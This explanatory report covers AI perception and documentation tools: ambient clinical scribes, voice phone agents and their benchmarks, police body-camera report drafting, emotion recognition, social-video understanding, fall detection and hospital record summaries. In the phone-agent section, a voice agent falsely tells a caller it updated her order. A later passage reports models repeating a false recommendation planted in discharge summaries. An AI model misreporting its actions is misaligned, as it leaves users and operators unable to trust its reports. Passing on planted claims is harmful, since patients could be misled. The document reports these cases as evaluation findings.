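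Editing records are a limited guide to the quality of notes. Physicians in Taylor's pilot changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A physician may leave a note unedited because it is good or because they did not read it. Two thirds of the notes that physicians rated had no faults, so most doctors were evidently changing sound drafts too.

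Clinicians mostly change the clinical content of AI-drafted notes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication, and only 7% were matters of style. Some edits corrected nonsense, such as a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra recorded as "one pump" instead of 500 mg. Others added what the doctor knew, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". A perfect transcript would prevent the first kind of edit but not the second, because the specialist may never have said "refractory" to the patient. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* makes the point more generally: "Accurate conversation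 capture does not guarantee clinically appropriate notes".

Another AI model can check a note for added or altered content, but it is much worse at finding omissions. In tests that Fox and colleagues describe from a companion paper, models that compared a note with its transcript scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting missing content, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes. These checkers also work from the transcript, so they can't recover anything the doctor saw but nobody mentioned.

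The doctor's signature also has a legal function. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and Fox and colleagues point out that this exemption depends on the review. If a company's software filed notes unsigned, the company would lose the basis for the exemption and would probably have to show a regulator an error rate and how it counted errors.

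## Phone agents and police recordings: speech in noise

The scribe studies could not separate mishearing from bad summarizing. Tests of phone agents come closer to doing so. A phone agent is software that talks with a caller and carries out the request, such as changing a flight or refunding an order. It hears the caller over a telephone line and usually acts before anyone can check what it heard. Unlike a scribe, it can ask the caller to repeat something.

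### The same tasks, typed and spoken

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 written tasks for testing customer-service agents into phone calls. The tasks came from Sierra, a company that sells such agents, and covered a shop (114 tasks), a phone company (114) and an airline (50). *τ-Voice* kept the company rules and database tools the same, so anyone can compare a voice agent's score with a text agent's.

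The language model GPT-4.1 plays the caller, writing lines that speech software reads aloud in one of seven voices. The caller says "um", gives details one at a time, and hangs up if the agent stays silent too long. It reads the agent's side of the call as a transcript, so mishearing by the caller can't affect the result.

In the clean condition, callers have American accents, the room is quiet and nobody interrupts. The realistic condition uses five other voices, four with strong accents and one of a woman in her eighties. Traffic or chatter plays in the background, and about once a minute a dog barks or a horn sounds, sometimes with three times the power of the voice. Callers cough, talk over the agent and say "hold on" to somebody else, and parts of the audio are muffled or drop out. Both conditions use standard telephone compression at 8,000 samples a second, which removes everything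 above 4,000 hertz, including much of what distinguishes "s" from "f". The phone line therefore lowers even the clean scores somewhat.

When the call ends, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state, so an agent that is pleasant to the caller but fails to make a required refund scores zero. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the caller certain things, and another model checks that it did.

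### What goes wrong on a call

For most requests, the agent must first find the caller's account. If it hears "Patil" when the caller said "Patel", the search finds nobody, and without an account the agent can't exchange or cancel anything, however well it understands the rules. Ray and colleagues found that this step, authentication, was the main bottleneck in the failures they studied. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter.

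The failed call printed in full starts this way. The caller, Mei Patel, has a Sichuan accent and is on a busy street. She wants to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct her address, but she has forgotten which email she used. Google's Gemini Live talks over her opening sentences, then searches the database for pat.doe@example.com, an address nobody had mentioned. When that fails, it asks her to spell her name. It talks over her again when she reaches the P of her surname, but she finishes the spelling and adds her postcode, and after a minute the agent has the right account.

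The agent then finds the jigsaw and offers a 500-piece one. Her "Yes, please" is muffled, and the agent is silent for five seconds until she gives up and moves on to her address. The agent corrects the address on her profile. She asks it to change her orders too, and it says it has updated one of them, although it never ran the command. The agent made one of the four changes the task required.

Mishearing could explain the lost exchange, since the agent may never have registered her answer, but it can't explain the false statement about the order. That error is also more dangerous for a company that wants to run calls without staff. A misheard name usually makes a search fail, and software can count failed searches and pass the call to a person. When the agent wrongly reports that an order has been changed, nothing in the call reveals the error, and Mei Patel thanked the agent and hung up.

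### How much of the gap is hearing

| Share of tasks completed | Shop | Airline | Phone company | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text, with reasoning | 81% | 83% | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, text, without reasoning | 76% | 53% | 34% | 54% |
| OpenAI voice agent, clean | 71% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| OpenAI voice agent, realistic | 45% | 40% | 21% | 35% |
| xAI voice agent, clean | 48% | 46% | 58% | 51% |
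| xAI voice agent, realistic | 39% | 36% | 40% | 38% |

Google's voice agent scored lower, at 31% on clean audio and 26% on realistic audio. GPT-4.1 is a fairer comparison for the voice agents than GPT-5, because GPT-5 can reason at length before answering, while GPT-4.1 does not and the voice agents had to reply in about a second. GPT-4.1 scored 54% in text. The best voice agent scored 47 points below GPT-5 on realistic audio, but 31 of those points are the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, both working from text. The remaining 16 or so points cover everything to do with speech, and only 3 of them appear on clean audio.

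The size of the hearing problem varies widely around these averages, depending on how much of the job is dictation. At the phone company, reasoning accounted for most of the difference, and xAI's voice agent beat GPT-4.1's text score by a wide margin. In the shop, where the work is largely taking down names, order numbers and addresses, reasoning added only 5 points in text. The OpenAI agent nearly matched GPT-4.1 there on clean audio but lost 26 points in realistic conditions.

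Ray and colleagues added the conditions to the shop calls one at a time to find out which mattered most. On average, accents lowered scores by 10 points, interruptions and other changes in turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. The effects varied widely between products. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and that of Google's by 1. These results come from single runs of 114 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

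Two people also went through 91 failed shop calls and labelled the first serious error in each. The simulated caller was at fault in 14. The other 77 began with a transcription error in 26 cases, a logical error in 29 and something the agent made up in 12, while the rest were silences and calls that ran out of time. Mishearing started only about a third of these 77 failures, even though the researchers had picked tasks that text models or voice agents on clean audio could usually do, which should have raised the share of hearing errors.

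### Adding reasoning to a voice model

If missing reasoning caused most of the gap, a voice model that reasons should close much of it. Sierra's later post *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025, with an early OpenAI model, to 67% in April 2026, with xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. Sierra attributes the last and largest increase, from 38% to 67% in about two months, to reasoning. The voice agent's score under realistic conditions was then higher than that of GPT-4.1 working from text.

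A new model may also hear better, so that jump does not isolate reasoning. A cleaner test changes only how much a single voice model reasons. The *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, allows this comparison. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live completed 26.2% of the tasks at its minimal reasoning setting and 37.7% at its high one, and GPT-Realtime-2 went from 30.8% to 39.8%. Extra reasoning therefore added 9 to 12 points in these two models. It can also delay the reply. Gemini took about one second to start speaking at the lower setting and three at the high one, which is a long silence on the phone.

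OpenAI's answer was to let its newer voice model, GPT-Live-1, pass deeper reasoning to other models while it keeps the conversation going, according to *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. The new model scored 59.3% when paired with a smaller reasoning model at low effort and 74.5% when paired with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort. The voice model was the same in both tests, so the 15-point gain came from the reasoning component, which doesn't receive the caller's audio.

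*𝜏-voice* gives Grok 67%, but Artificial Analysis measured 52.1% for the same model in May, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Artificial Analysis generates its own caller voices from adapted versions of Sierra's descriptions and averages three runs where it can, as its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains. For two OpenAI models and one from Google, the two sets of scores are within four points of each other, and Artificial Analysis has the higher figure for both OpenAI models, so its test is not harder across the board. The larger gap seems to be specific to Grok. One guess is that the different voices caused it, since an earlier xAI model was the most sensitive to accents in Ray and colleagues' tests, and a model like that would suffer most from a change of callers.

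By early December 2026, Phonic 1.1 led the Artificial Analysis table at 82.8%, followed by its predecessor Phonic 1 at 79.9%, Gemini 4 Live at 75.0%, GPT-Live-1 with Astra at 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. The company has since introduced a second version of the test whose scores are not comparable with the first. The older models in the table still have their May scores, so the column appears to use the first version. If so, the best voice agent is close to the 85% that text models reached in the spring, though text models have improved since.

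Artificial Analysis also has real people call the agents with simpler requests, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas for under $45. Gemini 3.8 Live made the right final booking or order in 94.6% of these calls, compared with a 30.1% success rate on Sierra's tasks. The scoring is lenient about names that callers did not spell out, which excuses the most common kind of mishearing. Still, the model probably does worse on Sierra's tasks mainly because they require harder reasoning.

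### Five calls, one request

A company deciding whether to leave an agent alone with callers needs to know whether it will handle the same request correctly each time. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice systems on 213 scenarios from an airline, a hospital's staff office and an IT help desk, running each scenario five times. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells software for such desks. A call counted as accurate only if the final database was exactly right and the agent stayed faithful to the rules and the facts and read out codes and amounts correctly.

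OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed 47% of the calls. It passed 71% of the scenarios at least once in five attempts, but its estimated chance of passing all five averaged only 28%. Across the 12 systems, the median gap between those two measures was 44 percentage points. A vendor's demonstration of a successful call is much closer to showing that a system can pass once than that it can pass every time.

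If the agent had an independent 47% chance of success on every attempt, it would pass all five attempts at a scenario about 2% of the time. It did far better than that, so some requests are reliably easy for it and others reliably hard. Once the company had worked out which were which, it could give the easy ones to the software and the rest to staff.

*EVA-Bench* also improves on the earlier work on accents. The accented callers in *τ-Voice* also differed from the American ones in manner (one was hurried and another sounded far away), so the accent may not have caused the whole loss. Bogavelli and colleagues kept the caller the same and added a French accent, coffee-shop noise or both. The effect depended on how the system was built. Seven of the 12 systems were chains, in which a speech recognizer produces a transcript for a separate language model. Their task completion rate fell by an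 average of 10 points with the accent, 10 with the noise and 19 with both. The three speech-to-speech models, in which a single model both listens and speaks, lost no more than 5 points on average, even with both. The other two were hybrids, which take in sound directly but use separate software to speak.

Chains lose more, probably because the language model cannot go back to the audio. If the recognizer gets one character of a booking code wrong, no later step can recover it. Across the seven chains, accuracy on names, codes and dates had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion. Chains that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of their tasks, against 60% for the others. Seven is a small sample, and chains with weak recognizers may also tend to have weak language models. The language model matters too, since two of the chains used the same recognizer and the one with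 the larger language model completed 61% of its tasks, against 47% for the other.

Companies can avoid many of these errors by controlling the input, which is an old remedy. They can ask callers to type an account number on the keypad or send them a link to confirm an address. This solves the problem for digits, but it helps less when a caller is driving, or can't find the number and wants to explain.

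### Tone of voice

Scoring a phone agent only by the final state of the database leaves out everything in the caller's voice except the words. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) gives the example of a bank's agent asking whether a customer recognizes a suspicious payment. A firm "yes" and a slow, doubtful one produce the same transcript and the same database entry, but a person at the bank would probably ask the doubtful caller another question. *VocalAffectBench* (2026) makes the same point about "that's fine", which can mean that the speaker agrees or has lost patience.

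*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tests whether voice agents use this information. One test is a small perception-gap measurement that compares how well an agent understands a caller's emotion from the sound and from the transcript alone. If the two results are the same, the agent is getting nothing from the voice. In another test, the caller agrees to something in a voice that suggests fear, confusion or reluctance. Three listeners rate each clip on a five-point scale without knowing which product made it.

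They found that some agents given the whole recording still responded largely to the words. A chain usually loses the tone when it transcribes the speech, however good its language model is. If an agent receives the sound but ignores the tone, its training probably gave it little reason to use the tone, and more or better training could change that.

Ayllon and colleagues work at Hume AI, which sells voice models and tests of them, so the company gains if buyers worry about tone. Their ratings also reflect which replies listeners thought were fitting, and listeners can misread a pause. The researchers did not check whether hesitant callers had been defrauded. A bank that does not trust software to detect doubt could have it ask a second question about every suspicious payment, though this would annoy customers who were sure.

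The Hugging Face post also gives a reason to distrust high scores on ordinary speech-recognition tests. Some models reproduced known mistakes in the tests' reference transcripts, and some filled in words that the testers had masked out of the audio. Those words were no longer in the audio, so the models had presumably been trained on the test material or learned its patterns. In one comparison, error rates were about four times as high for speech over noise as for speech over music, a difference that a single score for "background audio" would hide.

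### Police reports from body cameras

Software that drafts a report from a recording can't ask anyone to repeat a name. Police departments in the United States now use such software to write up incidents. The best-known product is Draft One, released in 2024 by Axon, which makes the Taser and is a leading supplier of police body cameras. The software transcribes the sound from the officer's camera, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in details where the draft has bracketed gaps, corrects the text and signs it.

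At its launch, Draft One used only the camera's audio, so a knife on a kitchen table appeared in the draft only if somebody mentioned it. The same problem arises with findings that a doctor doesn't say aloud. The police in Anchorage, Alaska, noticed this limitation in a trial, but decided against the product mainly because it had not saved officers much time. The microphone can also pick up things that an officer misses. A sergeant in Oklahoma City told the Associated Press in 2024 that a draft had included the colour of the suspects' car, which a colleague had mentioned but the sergeant did not remember hearing.

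The Utah case shows that background voices can end up in a draft police report. In the winter of 2025–26, police in Heber City were testing Draft One and a rival product, Code Four, when a draft report described an officer turning into a frog. A sergeant told the television station Fox 13 that Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Press accounts usually attribute the draft to Draft One, although the department was testing both products.

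The software may have transcribed every word correctly, but it still failed at perception because it treated dialogue from a television as part of the incident. Better reasoning could also have caught the mistake, since an officer cannot turn into a frog. Dialogue from a crime drama would be harder to catch. A line such as "he's got a gun" would fit a police report, and neither a language model nor a tired officer would have an obvious reason to question it.

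Evidence on the accuracy of these drafts is thin. Adams and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, ran a randomized trial in a New Hampshire police department and found that the software did not make report writing faster, but they measured time rather than accuracy. Axon has published a blind comparison in which its drafts did as well as officers' own narratives or better. The graders scored qualities such as completeness, neutrality and coherence, which is different from checking each statement against the footage, so a fluent draft with one invented sentence could still score well.

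The rules rely on the officer's review. Since 2025, Utah has required a police report written with generative AI to carry a notice, and its author to certify that they checked it for accuracy. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a similar notice and the officer's signature. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, went further in 2024, telling police that they would not accept AI-drafted narratives for the time being. They worried that an officer might miss an error the software had made and swear to a statement that contained it.

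Like a doctor signing a scribe's note, the officer was there and may remember what the microphone missed. But an officer who corrects a draft starts from its version of events instead of recalling them first, as writing a report from scratch would require. An error in the draft could become part of what the officer remembers and later repeats in court. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts even with the patient's message in front of them, and an officer at the end of a shift may not replay an hour of video.

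Outsiders have had little way to tell how carefully officers check the software's drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft, so nobody could later tell which sentences came from the software and which from the officer. California now requires departments to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. An auditor with the draft, the signed version and the footage could count the software's errors and see how many the officer corrected.

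## Faces, gestures and social situations

A camera can pick up gestures that a microphone misses, but reading people involves three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. The simplest is detecting a movement, such as a pupil raising a hand or a patient swinging her legs out of bed. Another is inferring a state such as pain, fear or confusion from visible signs. The third is understanding a social situation, such as whether two boys are fighting or playing.

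A nurse uses detection when she sees a patient trying to stand, and inference when she decides that he is in pain although he denies it. A teacher uses detection to count raised hands, and inference when she explains fractions again because the class looks lost. Police officers and shop staff probably depend most on understanding situations. An officer who arrives at a fight has to tell the attacker from the man trying to pull him off, even though both may be shouting and holding somebody's arm. A shop assistant who sees a customer put a bottle in a pram wants to know whether the customer is stealing it or just has her hands full.

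### What a face reveals

Psychologists disagree about how much anyone can infer from a face. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that each emotion has its own facial expression, so a scowl means anger. At the time, Microsoft offered software that it said could detect eight states, including contempt, from video of a face. Such software works only if people usually make the predicted face when they feel the emotion and seldom make it otherwise.

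Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies, with 3,599 participants, in which people made the face predicted for their emotion in about 19% of emotional episodes. Most studies didn't record how often people make the same face without the emotion. In a field study of 55 judo fighters who had just won, eight gave the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

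Durán and Fernández-Dols published a later version of the meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions* (2021), which found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably produce their predicted expressions. The best reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), by other psychologists, accepted these numbers but drew the opposite conclusion. It pointed out that the association is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and argued that it would have been larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not excluded some studies, such as those of amusement.

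Both sides can be right. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation, and a shop or a hospital has to judge one person at a time. Barrett's figure, reported in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), is that people scowl in about 25% of angry episodes. Suppose 100 of a shop's 1,000 customers are angry and 25 of them scowl. Suppose also that 5% of the other 900, or 45 people, scowl because they are concentrating or have a headache. The 5% is a guess, since the studies seldom measured this rate. A camera that detected every scowl would then flag 70 people, of whom 25 were angry, and miss the other 75 angry customers.

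Defenders of the link between emotion and expression also no longer rely on the face alone. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and count voice, gaze, head movements and touch among the signals. For *More than just smiling* (2026), Manokara, Teulings and colleagues filmed 163 young Dutch speakers as they recalled moments of 22 positive emotions. Nine emotions had a facial pattern of their own, eight shared a pattern with one other emotion, and five, including admiration, had none. The participants chose the seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most strongly, and a camera in a waiting room would not have that information.

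Barrett and colleagues also think that faces carry meaning, but that the meaning depends on context. *Context Reconsidered* illustrates this with a close-up of a woman's face that seems to show distress. The full photograph shows Serena Williams in triumph after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A wider shot would have corrected the mistake, but a higher-resolution image of the face would not.

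### A ceiling that better cameras can't lift

Barrett and colleagues point out that every test of emotion recognition needs someone to decide which emotion was present, whether the participant, the scientist or an observer. Reported accuracy is therefore agreement with that person's judgment, which others may dispute.

Suppose observers split 70/30 on every face in a test. For one face, 70% might see annoyance and 30% concentration. If the test takes one random observer's answer as correct, no system can average more than 70%, however good its camera. If the test uses the majority's answer, a system could score 100%, but it would be predicting what most observers think and could still be wrong about the person.

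Software already classifies spontaneous facial expressions about as well as people do. According to *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases*, observers typically classify them correctly 15% to 65% of the time, and software 50% to 70%. A nurse's advantage is that she can ask the patient where it hurts, press gently and watch the reaction. Software that can talk could ask too, and the answer would probably help it more than a sharper image.

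### Short clips of people together

Understanding a situation is easier to test, because observers agree much more about whether two people are talking than about what either feels. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared participants in Johns Hopkins University's online studies with more than 350 AI models on 250 three-second clips. At least ten people rated each clip on features such as the size of the scene, whether people faced each other, and how much they communicated or acted together.

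The researchers fed the clips to the models and recorded the models' internal activity instead of asking them questions. Using 200 of the clips, they fitted a simple formula that turned this activity into a predicted rating. They then measured how well the predictions matched people's average ratings on the other 50, with the raters' agreement with each other as the ceiling.

Image models did well on the physical layout and poorly on what people were doing together. OpenAI's CLIP, one of the better ones, reached a correlation of 0.77 for scene size and 0.78 for whether people faced each other, but only 0.32 for acting jointly. Language models given written captions of the clips did much better on acting jointly, with one reaching 0.71.

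Text was more useful than pictures of the same scene, which suggests a perception gap. But the captions came from people whom the researchers had asked to describe the "actions and interactions", so the captioners had already done the social perception and put it into words such as "talking". The comparison is therefore better evidence that the information matters than that the language models understood it. Popular Science's *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues* notes that most of the models were openly available, some of them several years old. One cause may be fairly easy to fix. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) traces much of the shortfall to missing information about how bodies are positioned in three dimensions, and most models improved when the researchers added it.

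### What the 2026 models can follow

Newer tests put questions directly to multimodal models. *SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) has 1,632 multiple-choice questions about the wearer's own movements in video from wearable cameras. Five people answered every question, which took more than 450 hours in total, and averaged 68.5%. Guessing would give 25%. The best of 37 models, Qwen3.6-27B, got 50.0%. The best closed model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 47.0%, though Google now has stronger models.

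| Kind of question | People's lead over the best model, in points |
|---|---|
| How many times the wearer repeated a movement | 45.3 |
| What happened after a particular repetition | 25.4 |
| How the two hands worked together | 25.3 |
| What an often unseen part of the body was doing | −1.1 |
| What the wearer would do next | −10.0 |

People led by most on questions where the answer was on the screen but spread over time. The models matched or beat people when nobody could see the answer, because the leg was out of view or the action hadn't happened yet, as one would expect if the models were guessing sensibly but seeing badly. A shortage of frames does not seem to explain the miscounting. In the main test the models received only 16 still frames from clips that averaged 36 seconds, or about one every two seconds, but when Tashkovska and colleagues gave nine models up to 64 frames, average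 accuracy rose by at most half a point. The researchers had also removed questions that at least two of four language models could answer without the video, which is sensible but lowers the models' scores.

*MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversation, which is closer to what happens at a hospital bedside. The 21 models had to identify who was speaking, who they were addressing, and who they meant by "she". The clips came from wearable cameras and from recordings of Werewolf, a party game in which some players lie about their roles. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest on the 12 main tasks, at 66.35%. It attributed remarks to the wrong person and often missed the moment when someone stopped talking to the camera wearer and turned to somebody else. On a ward, a model that made these mistakes could treat a question meant for the nurse as one for the patient.

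Training closed much of the gap between small and large models. After Du and colleagues trained a small open model, D-ORCA-8B, on more than 28,000 further questions, its score rose from 37.59% to 62.95%. The shortage of examples that Autor points to therefore seems to explain part of the weakness. But the training and test clips came from the same collections, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained on clips of Werewolf players would do better in a police interview room.

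Signs in a sign language have dictionary definitions, so there is no dispute about what they mean. Even so, multimodal models scored far below people on *CNSL-bench* (2026), a test of Chinese national sign language.

The meaning of other gestures depends on the setting. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) combined 600 photographs of six hand gestures with eight written scenarios, including a building site, a hospital ward and a care home, and asked models to name the gesture and choose the right response. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. Ignoring the photograph and always choosing the most common answer for the scenario would have scored 58.3%.

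Kim and colleagues then replaced the photograph with a written description of the gesture, which is nearly the comparison needed to measure the perception gap. The models improved by 0.4 to 3.2 points, and none scored above 56.2%, so perception wasn't what limited them on this test. In the care home, an extended thumb and little finger, the gesture for a telephone call, was meant to show that a resident alone in the room wanted help. GPT-4o usually recognized the gesture, but in about half of the ward and care-home cases it answered that no action was needed.

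The model dates from 2024, and newer ones reason much better, so the score is out of date. The answer key is also open to dispute, because the researchers and a few colleagues chose the correct response to each of the 48 combinations by discussion. Another group might have decided that a resident making a telephone sign wants to ring her daughter.

### Watching for falls

Detecting a movement is already useful in care. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a ceiling camera in a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. The camera uses near-infrared light, so it works in the dark, and it measures how far away things are. Software in the device tracks 18 points on the body and sends an alert if the movement looks like a fall.

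Two researchers watched 6,272 hours of recordings without knowing what the software or the staff had reported, and counted 74 falls. The software had detected 39 (52.7%) and the staff had recorded 21 (28.4%). Of the software's alerts, 45.3% were for real falls, so it raised about 47 false alarms, or one per room every five or six days, while the staff reported no false falls.

After the first four residents, the developers updated the software to fix problems such as failing to pick out the person in the infrared image. On the remaining residents, it caught 23 of 34 falls, while the staff caught 10, but 58% of its alerts were false. At that rate, a home with 50 such rooms would get about eleven false alarms a day. These figures are rough because only six residents fell during the study, some of them many times.

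The software did better than the staff mainly because, unlike them, it was in the room all day. Perfect detection would spare staff the walk to false alarms, but a carer would still have to pick up residents who fall. *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals* describes the same division of labour in Swedish hospitals, where ceiling sensors detect patients getting out of bed and staff decide whether to respond.

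It is less clear whether alerts prevent injuries. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* compared monitored hospital patients with similar unmonitored ones. The monitored patients had 17 falls (1.017 per 1,000 patient-days), six of which caused injuries serious enough to count. The unmonitored patients had 20 falls (1.286 per 1,000 patient-days), four of which caused such injuries. With so few falls, both differences could easily be due to chance.

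### Where the law removes the use

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, however accurate they are, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines for breaking the Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to BABL AI's *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the main reason for the ban is the imbalance of power, which makes it hard for workers and students to refuse. Human review would not lift the ban, so a school could not use software that marks pupils as confused from their faces, even if a teacher checked every result.

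The European Commission's non-binding guidelines distinguish detecting an expression from inferring an emotion. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that software may identify that someone is smiling, but concluding that the person is happy counts as emotion recognition. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, the guidelines treat pain and fatigue as physical states, so the ban doesn't cover a system that watches a pilot for tiredness. It also doesn't cover a system that infers emotions from written text. The legal distinction doesn't match the scientific one, because pain can't be observed directly any more than fear can, and software would often have to infer both from the same face.

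Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk but does not ban it under this article. For example, the guidelines say that a call centre may use software to track its customers' emotions from their voices. It would need a medical or safety reason to use the same software on its employees.

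## Incomplete records and facts nobody wrote down

Hospital staff turn much of what they see and hear into text. Nurses record temperatures, radiologists describe scans, and doctors list drugs. Software that works from these records doesn't have to see or hear the patient, but it can still get the facts wrong. It may misread a page, such as a faxed letter. Even if it reads every page correctly, two pages may disagree, or one may repeat something that is no longer true. The fact it needs may also be missing because nobody asked or nobody wrote down the answer.

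Misreading is now a small problem for the best models, at least on clear print. The model Menz and colleagues tested with smart glasses rarely misread a drug packet. Most hospital notes are typed, so the tools described below had no handwriting to decipher, and their errors must have other causes.

### A summary tool in seven hospitals

The American company Epic makes record software for hospitals. One of its newer tools, IP Insights, uses generative AI to summarize a patient's notes. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated it across a seven-hospital health system, and Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results.

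The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. To check them, the researchers built an AI detector that splits each summary into single statements and looks for invented ones. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 statements. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 statements in the other 671 summaries.

That is about seven flagged statements in an average summary of 60. If the detector is right, almost every summary contains something invented. But five summaries are too few to show that it is reliable, and a detector can also flag a true statement because it failed to find the note that supports it. In a Stanford pilot of hospital summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a review of 100 summaries found invented content in only 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%, Hughes reports for TechTarget.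 The software and the hospitals differ, but a gap that wide probably also comes from how each team counted, as it did with scribes' notes.

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be too harsh, because hospital records are extremely repetitive. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) found that half of the words in more than 100 million notes from one American health system duplicated earlier text about the same patient. A good summary could skip the duplicates, but it would still have to draw on far more than 5.8% of the notes unless most of the rest were irrelevant to its purpose.

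An earlier version of Epic's summary tool shows how a limit on input length can leave information out of a summary. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, who tried the tool in 2024. It ran on the original GPT-4 and could handle 8,192 tokens, or perhaps 6,000 words, including its own output. Of 147 summaries with written comments, physicians complained of missing information in 46, technical limits in 27, and invented or wrong content in only 5. One physician wrote that the tool had managed only two notes.

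Current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so that limit reflects the product's age and the price of computing. But some of the errors had nothing to do with length. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although the tool had read the note containing that fact. Another described a "severe" narrowing of a heart valve as moderate.

Bodanki and colleagues also had the tool write 385 summaries a second time. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning, so two doctors who open the same chart an hour apart may learn different things about the patient. Of the clinicians they surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification, which is too many if the detector is even roughly accurate.

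### Old text with a new date

Copied notes create a problem that giving an AI system more of the record doesn't solve. Suppose a doctor writes in 2019 that a patient is allergic to penicillin, an allergy clinic disproves it in 2021, and other doctors go on pasting the 2019 paragraph into their notes until 2026. The record contains thirty mentions of the allergy and one of the test. Counting mentions gives the wrong answer, and so does trusting the latest entry, because the pasted paragraph carries the date it was pasted.

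To get it right, a reader has to work out that the thirty mentions are one observation, find where it first appeared, and notice that the clinic's test is the only new evidence since. This is reasoning from text, which models have become much better at, and their scores on clinical summaries have improved too. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reported that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits had invented content and 47% left out something clinically relevant. The later Stanford figures, for hospital stays, were 2% and 25%. The comparison is loose because the material and the reviewers were different, but invented content seems to have fallen much further than omissions.

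Models can also accept false claims too readily when a document is well written. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries and tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts, according to HIT Consultant (2026). One note told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk for the symptoms, and several models repeated this as ordinary medical guidance. Eyal Klang, who heads generative AI there, said a claim's wording influenced these models more than its accuracy did.

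A faithful summary of that discharge note should mention the milk, since the hospital did give the advice. The failure is passing it on without a warning. A model with better medical knowledge would probably object to the milk, as a careful doctor would. Neither would object to a planted dose of 10 mg in place of the true 20 mg if both doses are common. The errors that clinical scribes introduce are often plausible in this way, and once a doctor has signed the note, they look like any other entry.

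### An AI checker for AI summaries

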